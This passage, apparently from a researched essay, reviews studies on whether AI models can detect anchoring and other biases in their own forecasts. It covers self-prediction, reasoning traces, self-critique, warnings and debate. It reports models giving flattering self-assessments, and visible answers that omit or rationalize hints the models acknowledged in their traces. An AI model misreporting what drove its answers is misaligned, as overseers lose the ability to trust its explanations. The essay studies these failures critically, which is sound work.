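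AI forecasts may also be less accurate on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions. He adds that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one in November. That surprise alone proves little, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but underestimating progress every year is much harder to attribute to luck. Some experts, however, don't think there is a problem with these forecasts.

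## Can a model tell when its forecast is biased?

Models can describe biases well, but there is little evidence that they can tell when a bias has changed one of their own forecasts. When a model writes "I may have anchored on your figure," it could be reporting how it arrived at the forecast, or repeating what psychology textbooks say about anyone who has just seen a number. Researchers have mostly studied this using exam questions, math problems and hiring decisions, so applying their results to forecasts takes some inference.

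### Four abilities

Suppose a user asks for the chance of a recession next year and mentions that a colleague guessed 40%. The model answers 30%, but without the colleague's guess it would have answered 20%. The model might be able to do four things about this bias, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

- Name the bias in general, by explaining what anchoring is. An ordinary psychology exam would test this.
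- Spot the bias in a given text, such as a report whose author starts from last year's figure and barely adjusts it. Researchers can test this with texts that experts have already labeled.
- Tell that the guess moved this particular forecast. Here researchers would ask many questions with and without a guess, repeating each one to average out the noise. They would then check whether the model reports an influence more often when its forecast really moved.
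- Tell how far the forecast moved, in this case by 10 points. This means comparing the model's estimate of each shift with the measured shift.

A model can identify the correct answer and still give a wrong one. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave GPT-OSS-120B a text version of Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after a group of actors has unanimously given a wrong answer. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, the model never went along with the group. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83% of the time, and in some responses it stated the correct length before overriding it. The model had apparently learned what participants in this experiment are supposed to do, although it may have treated the name as an instruction.

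Mentioning anchoring by name in the prompt had no comparable effect. With or without the mention, anchors didn't affect the model's answers when it could recall the fact, but almost completely determined them when the quantity was invented. Relying on the anchor may have been reasonable for invented quantities, because the model had no other information about them.

Spotting biases in text is harder than defining them. *BAIT* (2026) tests whether models can find passages in news articles that are likely to trigger a reader's biases. It scores them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses real cases or reports false ones. The average score was 0.89 for illusory truth, the tendency to believe repeated claims, though *BAIT* cautions that this overstates the models' ability. The average for the bandwagon effect was only 0.34. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on four of the biases but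 scored 0.13 on hindsight bias, which it found in an average of 1.7 articles when the answer key listed 11.

The models also over-reported the biases with the most recognizable cues, such as deference to authority. A model that looks for such cues would report this bias whenever a forecasting question quotes an expert, even if the expert's number didn't affect the answer.

### Predicting their own behavior

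The other two abilities require a model to know something about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. These covered demographic bias, sycophancy, capability, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), misuse, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. They tested six small to mid-size models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

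In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero.

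They varied what the predictor knew and whom the question was about. These are the average correlations over all models and evaluations:

| Information available | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's past behavior | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
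| The model's past behavior | A separate model, about this model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |

Models' direct self-reports barely correlated with their behavior (+0.04). The correlation rose to +0.24 when models saw the exact items, but it was +0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general", a difference small enough to be chance. If models had special knowledge of themselves, asking about their own behavior should have given the higher correlation. Each model's answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27).

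Similarity between the models may explain why self-prediction was weak in the capability evaluation, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, leaving little for a model to know about itself in particular. It doesn't explain why self-prediction was also weak in some of the agent evaluations, where the figure reached about 97%.

Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Seeing the exact items reduced this gap to 9 points. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. This pattern looks a lot like the bias blind spot in people.

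The frontier models' direct self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', though the data can't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behavior taught them to predict some narrow aspects of it. But the training also changed that behavior, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the training.

The study did not test probability forecasts. Its sycophancy evaluation, the closest to the biases discussed here, showed the same pattern: +0.03 for direct self-report and, with the exact items, +0.37 for questions about the model and +0.43 for questions about AI agents in general. Predicting a rate over many situations is also a different task from noticing an influence on one answer, and a model that fails at the first could still manage the second. The results apply most directly to questions like "Do you tend to anchor?", and they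 suggest that the answer will describe AI models in general, in somewhat flattering terms.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace might reveal more than a self-report, because the model writes it before answering. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but that the models don't mention in their traces. They had one language model read a few applications and suggest details that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or writing style. For each detail, they produced two versions of each application that differed in that detail, and compared the decisions of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. An influence counted as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

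In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. A forecaster could similarly call a 15% base rate "substantial" after seeing a high anchor and "fairly low" after seeing a low one.

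The unmentioned effects were modest, between 1.5 and 6 points, and some of the individual flips were probably due to chance, in which case there was no influence for the trace to include. The method also misses any influence that the first model doesn't suggest, but it works reasonably well on the influences it tests. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor certain applicants and hide it, the method detected 85% of these biases.

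Models differ greatly in how often they mention demographic details. GPT-4.1 mentioned one detail related to race in 6% of its original responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But Grok sometimes mentioned demographic details only to call them irrelevant, so a response that mentions a detail does not always acknowledge that it influenced the forecast.

Most users see only the final answer, which leaves out even more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The models gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace but not in its visible answer. It acknowledged the hint in both places in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.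 Someone who read only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint about two-thirds of the time.

Much of this is brevity rather than concealment. The most common pattern was a long trace followed by a single letter, which omits every reason, not just the hint. A few cases are more worrying, such as a question about diabetes where DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that the medical evidence supported an option other than the hinted one. Its visible answer justified the hinted option with a physiological mechanism that appears nowhere in the trace. This is a clear case of rationalization, a justification that does not state what produced the answer.

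Young's percentages are approximate. He detected acknowledgment by searching for keywords, some of which, such as "source" and "pattern", can easily appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint. The 10,506 cases also include any wrong answer that matched the hint, and the model might have given some of those without the hint.

### How a hint can tilt a trace without a false sentence

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that an unmentioned influence can be subtler than a lie that a careful reader could find in the trace. They started with 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a small reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they selected a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

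They then pasted the first sentence of the trace into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they added sentences, rather than jumping in frequency at one sentence. Even without the hint, the model usually continued the reasoning rather than rejecting it as flawed.

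Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". While writing a trace, a model makes many small choices about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider, and a hint can influence each of them. The word "Wait", which often appears when a model is about to reconsider, was 30% less common in traces written with a hint.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because pasting in more of any trace will probably move the model toward the answer that trace ends in. The drop in the use of "Wait" is more convincing on this point, since it comes from comparing traces written with and without a hint.

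A forecast could drift in the same way. Suppose a model would normally give an event a 20% chance, but the user mentions 60%. The model then writes a ten-step trace in which each step raises the odds by about 10.5%. For example, it picks a slightly more alarming set of past cases, mentions one more warning sign, or leaves out a reason for doubt. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.105¹⁰, or about 0.68, which is a probability of about 40%. The forecast has doubled, although every sentence in the trace may be true and no single step looks unreasonable.

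Readers might still detect the bias by comparing many traces. In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B evaluate résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. The kinds of sentences in the traces, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified, statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. The bias was largely visible as a pattern across hundreds of traces, even though the models almost never mention race or gender as a reason.

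A model's first guess can also bias its reasoning trace. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how confident three small models were in each possible answer before the models wrote any reasoning. When Mistral-7B, the model they analyzed most closely, was confident at the start, it wrote shorter traces containing more explanation of the favored answer and less rejection of the others. It also tended to finish with its initial answer, even when that answer was wrong. These are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and easy questions might also produce short, one-sided traces. But they are a reason not to treat a trace that supports the model's first estimate as independent evidence for it.

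### When traces do mention the influence

Traces mention hints more often than the most pessimistic results suggest. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young had a language model judge the traces from almost the same set of cases. The judge found that 69.7% acknowledged the hint, and the rate ranged from 35.5% when the hint was an earlier answer to 79.4% when it came from an unethical source. These rates depend heavily on the counting method. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the judge found acknowledgment in 53.9% of traces, while a keyword search found it in 97.3%.

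A trace also isn't false just because it fails to mention a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They measured a hint's direct effect on the answer by adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the trace the model had written without it. To measure the hint's effect through the reasoning, they removed it from the prompt but substituted a trace written under its influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, traces that never mentioned it still carried part of its effect, so they did more than justify an answer the model had already chosen.

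They also sampled many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. When the hint was metadata or a visual mark, more attempts made little difference in these models. A model can reach about 90% even if it mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is then 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user who asks such a model once would usually see a trace that doesn't mention the hint.

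In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue strongly against relying on traces as explanations. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but respond that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous in fields such as medicine. If a forecasting model's trace mentions an anchor, that is a reason to check the forecast, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the anchor had no effect.

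Even when a model mentions an influence in its reasoning, the mention is weak evidence of whether the influence changed its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) added misleading material to 500 math problems, including irrelevant numbers close to the right answer, such as a sign displaying 72 in a problem whose answer was 71. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally robust, with previously correct answers turning wrong in 1.3% and 1.2% of trials. But GPT-4o flagged the added material in its reasoning traces in only 13% of trials, compared with 75% for Claude.

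Someone reading the traces would probably conclude, wrongly, that Claude was much better at resisting these influences. In 10 of the 18 trials where Claude's answer turned wrong, Claude had flagged the misleading material in its trace. These failures are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and some may have had other causes, since GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Sun and colleagues describe acknowledgment as a feature of the text rather than evidence of internal awareness.

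### Real but narrow self-knowledge

The best evidence that a model can report how strongly a factor influences its choices comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people, such as a "Macbeth" shopping for a condo. Each person had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

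The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4o's actual weights and 0.50 with GPT-4o-mini's. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75, even for imaginary people whose weights had not appeared in those examples.

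This is a useful kind of self-knowledge, but it concerns stable preferences that the models had learned from dozens of examples each. A colleague's guess of 40% affects a single forecast and doesn't create a lasting preference. A model might be able to report that it generally gives ceiling height a lot of weight, but not that a number in the last message moved its answer by 10 points.

Models can also misreport how they reached an answer. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation, but when asked how it had done this, it described the method schoolchildren learn, adding the digits and carrying the one.

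Researchers have also tested whether models can report their internal states. Anthropic altered Claude models' internal activity, and the models sometimes detected the change. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported this as internal tampering, which suggests that they could detect something unusual but not identify its source. Claude was not among the four and might have done better. Detecting that something is unusual could still help a forecaster, but it wouldn't show that the colleague's guess was the cause.

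The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on introspection as mixed and concludes that if models can introspect, the ability is narrow, unreliable and dependent on the experimental setup.

### When is an explanation evidence about the cause?

A model's account of its own bias is evidence about the cause only if the model gives that account more often when the bias really affected the answer. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

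odds of influence after the report = odds before × P(report if influenced) / P(report if not influenced).

Suppose anchors move 30% of a model's forecasts. If the model reports anchoring in 80% of the cases where an anchor moved its forecast and 75% of the cases where none did, a report raises the probability that an anchor moved the forecast only from 30% to 31%. The explanation may be fluent and psychologically accurate, but it reflects only general knowledge about anchoring. If the model instead reports anchoring in 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, a report raises the probability to 77%, which makes the same explanation good evidence of anchoring.

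Researchers can't tell from the wording of the explanation which of these models wrote it. They have to measure the two rates by comparing the model's forecasts with those of a copy that wasn't given the anchor. Bose's results suggest a convenient way to do this, because the same kind of anchor had no effect on known facts and a very large effect on invented quantities. A model that reports anchoring equally often for both is repeating what it learned about human psychology, not detecting its own bias. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls a similar requirement grounding, meaning that a change in the internal state must change the report.

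An accurate report needn't come from self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate behavior alone often isn't enough to establish introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses experiments in which models inferred their temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. A different model that read the same prompt and text could infer it just as well. A forecast can be tested in the same way, by showing a second model the prompt and the answer and asking whether the anchor had an effect. If the second model does as well as the first, the first was probably relying on clues available to any reader. Its report can still be useful, but asking the model that made the forecast has no advantage over asking another model.

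A model could use textbook knowledge alone to give a plausible estimate of how far an anchor moved its forecast. People typically move about halfway toward an anchor, and a model that reported the same figure for itself might be right on average. Its estimates would show knowledge of its own forecasts only if they were larger for the questions where the anchor moved it further, and tracked those differences better than estimates from a second model using the same rule of thumb.

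## Do warnings, self-critique or longer reasoning reduce bias?

Even if a model can't tell when its forecast is biased, a user might get a better one by warning it about a bias, letting it reason for longer, or asking it to criticize and revise its answer. Each of these often changes the forecast, and the new explanation may sound more careful. But in the few tests scored against real outcomes, warnings and self-critique barely improved accuracy. Longer reasoning sometimes makes forecasts more accurate, though there is little sign that it removes bias.

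### Warning a model that it is optimistic

In a small test in *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate the probability of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from about 49.5% to 46%. Cho and Koshiyama compared this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0, the amount by which its probabilities of success and failure together exceed 100%, and concluded that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

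That comparison doesn't work, because Skew depends on the sum of two answers and the 3.6 points are a change in an average. The same drop is compatible with very different results:

- If the average covers success and failure questions equally, their sum fell by 7.2 points and Skew fell to +2.8. The warning then removed almost three-quarters of it.
- If the average covers only success questions, and the answers about failure stayed the same, Skew fell to +6.4.
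- If the model lowered its success estimates by 3.6 points and raised its failure estimates by 3.6, as the warning asked, Skew stayed at +10.0.

Cho and Koshiyama do not report Skew after the warning, so we can't tell which of these happened.

GPT-5.4 may also not have needed the warning, since it had rated failure as slightly more likely than success in the pilot. The scenarios are invented, so nobody can check whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

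### Warnings scored against real outcomes

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, did check forecasts against outcomes. They gave four models 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. A control prompt simply asked for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added or changed something. These are the results for ten of them:

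| Change to the prompt | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0 | 13.4 |
| Don't be influenced by initial values or assumptions | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Don't favor round numbers | +0.011 | 14.1 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Consider whether you overlooked anything | −0.005 | 14.9 |
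| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Out of 100 similar cases, how many? | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers, then choose the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

The warnings against anchoring and overconfidence made almost no difference to accuracy. With the overconfidence warning, the models' forecasts were slightly further from 50% than with the control prompt, so the warning didn't make them more cautious. The anchoring warning brought forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt in the study, but didn't make them more accurate.

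In the main analysis, only the two worst prompts differed significantly from the control. The margin of error on each change is about 0.011, so any of the others could still have a small benefit. A simpler analysis, which didn't account for the same questions and models recurring, favored the base rate prompt, the "100 similar cases" prompt and one that asked for a general principle. If those gains are real, it may be because these prompts give the model something to do, whereas a warning about overconfidence doesn't supply a base rate.

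The Bayesian prompt told models to start from a prior probability and update it on the specific information. Although this is sound advice, forecasts became less accurate and moved further from 50% than under any other prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying skill.

A second experiment added the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts. Some combined the best short prompts, and others came from earlier research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. None significantly improved accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. One prompt, written by superforecasters, asked for odds, then for odds under several conditions, then for a final answer. It made the Brier score worse by 0.023.

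All of these models are now about two years old. The anchoring result is also narrower than it seems, because the researchers did not plant anchors in the questions, so the warning may have had little anchoring to remove.

*CogBias* did include deliberate triggers, and Huang and colleagues found that prompts meant to counter them helped with some biases but made others worse. On problems testing judgment biases such as anchoring, the prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without the trigger. On opinion questions, the prompts made the models much less likely to choose an option just because it came first.

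One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can ignore the order of the options when told it is irrelevant. A warning about anchoring is less useful, because the model still has to work out what it would have answered without the anchor.

### Telling a model to be rational

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) told twelve models to think of themselves as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility, then asked them standard questions from psychology experiments. Rational answers became 4.3 percentage points more common on questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, and 3.3 points more common on questions about beliefs, which are closer to forecasting. The statistical support for the second increase was weaker.

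Assigning the role changed how the models described their own thinking more than it changed their answers. On the preference questions, models were 6.6 percentage points more likely to report high confidence and 11.4 points more likely to say they had reasoned analytically. Some of the reported change in reasoning may have been real, since answers labeled analytical were also more often rational. But a user who judged the role's effect by how thoughtful the model sounded would probably overestimate it.

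Fuller instructions didn't help. On three questions about gambles, Bini and colleagues found that adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility worked no better than the role alone. Adding a summary of the mistakes people make with gambles, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29 points and made typical human errors about 20 points more common.

They attribute this to information overload. The models may instead have treated the summary as a description of how to behave, much as GPT-OSS-120B conformed far more often when the prompt named Asch's experiment. Either way, listing more biases does not make a prompt safer. Three questions are too few to show how common the problem is, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may well handle such a list better.

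Instructions also seem to do little about extrapolation, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe earlier research in which telling models to reason rationally barely affected extrapolation. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B on examples instead. The model forecast the next numbers in a series generated by a random process. The researchers knew the process, so they could calculate the best possible forecast.

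In the series where past values had no bearing on the future, outcomes fell an average of about 4.6 units below the untrained model's forecast for every 10 units it had raised that forecast. The model was then trained on about 30,000 examples paired with the best forecasts, which a warning can't supply. After training, the shortfall was about 0.7 units per 10-unit increase and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

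### Does longer reasoning help?

The cleanest way to test whether longer reasoning reduces bias is to vary the amount of reasoning within a single model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this with 30 short management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four developers answered each scenario with and without the biasing material, ten times per condition, for 12,350 calls in total. The reasoning models ran with reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

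The bias score for each scenario is

s = k × (average answer with the material − average answer without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options on the answer scale and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction people usually do. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option.

Reasoning models were not less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their absolute bias scores were 0.031 higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer.

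The token limits didn't reliably control how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens at the lowest limit above zero and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 didn't follow the limits and usually wrote well over a thousand tokens at every setting. Kraishan was therefore right to analyze the tokens each model had used, but they covered a narrow range. The most reasoning in any condition averaged about 3,400 tokens, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

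Anchoring was the only bias that moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's. It did so in all seven models, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. On framing, where people's appetite for risk depends on whether the wording mentions gains or losses, the models reliably moved the opposite way from people. Three other biases also leaned the opposite way in every model, but five scenarios per bias are too few to establish those reversals.

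When the prompt included an extra line instructing models to restate every number in it before answering, the average anchoring score fell by 0.015, about as large a reduction as any in the experiment. The score fell in all five anchoring scenarios, but the change was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Even if the reduction is real, it removed only about a tenth of the anchoring effect.

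Reasoning can still improve forecasts in ways other than reducing bias. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved in May 2026. An ordinary version that reasoned and searched the web was markedly less accurate at low effort. The effort level had much less effect on a version that followed a fixed structure for breaking down each question.

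So a user who turns reasoning down to save money may get a worse forecast. But the benefit could come from searching better or reading the question more carefully, without reducing any anchoring effect. The structured version also beat the market price by a wide margin, which is unusual enough to suspect that some later information leaked into the searches.

There is also evidence that too much reasoning reduces accuracy. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted labels that experts had assigned, such as their confidence in statements about the climate. Its accuracy on the climate statements fell sharply once the reasoning limit went above 256 tokens, to a low of 35.7% at 768. On a second set of questions, accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with it. The model is old and the task only loosely resembles forecasting,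 so I would not infer much about current forecasters from these results.

### Why self-critique often fails

In 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models could not improve their reasoning through self-critique without outside feedback. Models have improved enormously since then, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a growing body of research that still finds self-correction limited without such feedback.

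Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. A critique can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) discusses research that measures the two separately. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the critique fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Afterward, the share of right answers is

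a + (1 − a)f − ab.

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, then on review fixes 30% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. It gains 3 points and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls to 88.5%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 60% would rise to 69%. Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a finding that they do, apparently because their errors are harder to correct.

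*Self-Debias* (2026), which deals with social stereotypes, found that using generic prompts to correct finished answers made performance much worse than leaving the answers uncorrected.

Few studies have tested self-critique on forecasting questions with known outcomes. In the most direct test, shown in the table above, asking for self-critique changed the Brier score by −0.004, well within the margin of error. The forecasts moved about three percentage points further from 50% on average, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

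Revising a forecast works better when the model learns something new between estimates. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked AI agents that updated their probabilities while researching a question. One agent's Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.200 at its first estimate to 0.160 at its last. In one case, the agent was forecasting whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and answered 98%. It then learned that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast in steps to 45%.

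That is a full correction, but it came from reading the question's rules, which introspection could not have revealed. A second agent, trained by a different method, became more confident during its research, from 69.8% to 74.9% on average, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183. The change in score may be noise, but the agent's accuracy did not improve as its confidence rose.

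### When models did correct their biases

The best evidence for self-critique comes from models that grade other models' answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 for seven biases, such as favoring longer answers or answers that cite an authority. Each model chose the better of two answers. The researchers then asked it whether a specific bias had influenced its choice, and let it choose again.

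Performance improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. The largest gain was Gemma's on the bias toward long answers, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. Warning the models beforehand was less reliable. It improved performance in 13 combinations and reduced it in seven, though some gains were large. On the authority test, for example, a warning raised Gemma's accuracy from 51% to 74.8%.

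Yin and colleagues accept that models may be unable to correct their reasoning unaided, but argue that a biased judge already has the knowledge to choose correctly and only needs a prompt to use it. This is a reasonable explanation of their results, and it suggests why bias is harder to correct in forecasts. A model that favors a long wrong answer to a math problem can check the math, but a model whose forecast has drifted toward a user's guess of 40% has no correct probability to check it against.

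The critics' prompts also named the bias to look for. When Claude was told to look for "any systematic bias" instead, its average gain over the seven tests fell from 3.1 points to about 1.8. The smaller gain is still encouraging, because users seldom know which bias is present. However, the general critique worked very well against bias from answer order but barely helped with bias from answer length.

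A third advantage is that the wrong answer always had the attractive feature in the three tests that Yin and colleagues built themselves. For the authority test, they added invented citations only to wrong answers. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%, so excessive suspicion could not lower a judge's score. Real experts are often right, so a forecaster that dismissed every figure from an expert would do badly.

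Even with these advantages, self-critique often failed on the authority test. Of Claude's 106 initial errors, self-critique fixed 28, while a warning beforehand fixed 62. Claude typically recognized in its critique that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its judgment was unbiased and didn't correct it.

Describing the first judgment in the prompt as another model's instead of Claude's own made almost no difference. This fits the earlier evidence that a model has no special insight into its own answers, but it doesn't show whether a different model would be a better critic.

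### How a correction overshoots

Repeatedly instructing a model to avoid toxic language or stereotypes can work well. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that such instructions made a small model's text less toxic over several rounds, until further rounds made little difference. When the researchers inserted instructions to be immoral partway through, the model's internal state immediately shifted toward toxicity. The model seems to have followed the instructions whether they were moral or immoral.

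This kind of push is harmless when less is always better, as with toxic language. But a probability can be too low as well as too high, so the same push can make a forecast worse.

Suppose a warning lowers every forecast by d, and the forecasts were too high by m on average. The Brier score then changes by

d² − 2dm.

This is negative, meaning an improvement, only if m is more than half of d. A drop of 3.6 points, like GPT-5.4's, would therefore help only if the forecasts had been more than 1.8 points too high on average. The drop would add about 0.0013 to the Brier score if the forecasts had been right on average, and about 0.0035 if they had been 3 points too low.

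These changes are small, but they can greatly distort a single forecast. If a model correctly gives a start-up a 10% chance of success, then lowers it by 3.6 points because of a warning about optimism, it has cut its estimate by more than a third. The effect could be worse for forecasts of disasters, because correcting for optimism should *raise* the probability of a famine. A model that treats the warning as a request for lower numbers might instead cut that probability from 5% to 1.4%. GPT-5.4's lower average is consistent with that mistake.

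A warning also has to describe a bias that the model actually has. Claude Sonnet 4.6's probabilities for success and failure added up to less than 100%, so a warning that lowered both would make them even less consistent. The models in Kraishan's experiment showed the reverse of the human framing effect, so a warning about framing could push them further in the wrong direction. Several models in Jhang's test similarly reversed hindsight bias. The overall bias scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction as the models reasoned more.

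Comparing forecasts made with different anchors can show whether a model has reduced its bias or only shifted its forecasts. Suppose a model answers 30% after a high anchor and 20% after a low one, and with a warning it answers 26% and 16%. Both forecasts are lower, but they still differ by ten points, so the anchoring bias is as large as before. If the answers had been 26% and 24%, the warning would have removed most of the anchors' effect.

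## Does debate between models correct their judgments?

Debate between models can correct mistakes, but on real forecasting questions it has usually been only slightly more accurate than combining the models' first answers. It is also less reliable when the models are copies of one another. Self-critique often fails because the critic has no information that the forecaster lacked. Another model may have used different evidence or reasoning, so it could detect an error that the forecaster would miss, but it may also share the forecaster's bias.

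### Two kinds of debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures. In an advocate debate, two models argue for opposite answers, whatever they would have answered themselves, and a judge (a person or another model) chooses between them. In a deliberation, several models answer independently, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. A vote or an average then usually decides the result.

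Either procedure might expose a bias. In the recession example, a colleague's guess of 40% raised the model's forecast from 20% to 30%. In a debate, the advocate arguing against a recession has a reason to point out that nothing supports the guess. In a deliberation among three models, if only one had read the guess, the other two would answer about 20%, and the first would have to explain why its forecast was higher. But if all three had read it, they would all answer about 30%, and each could take the others' agreement as confirmation.

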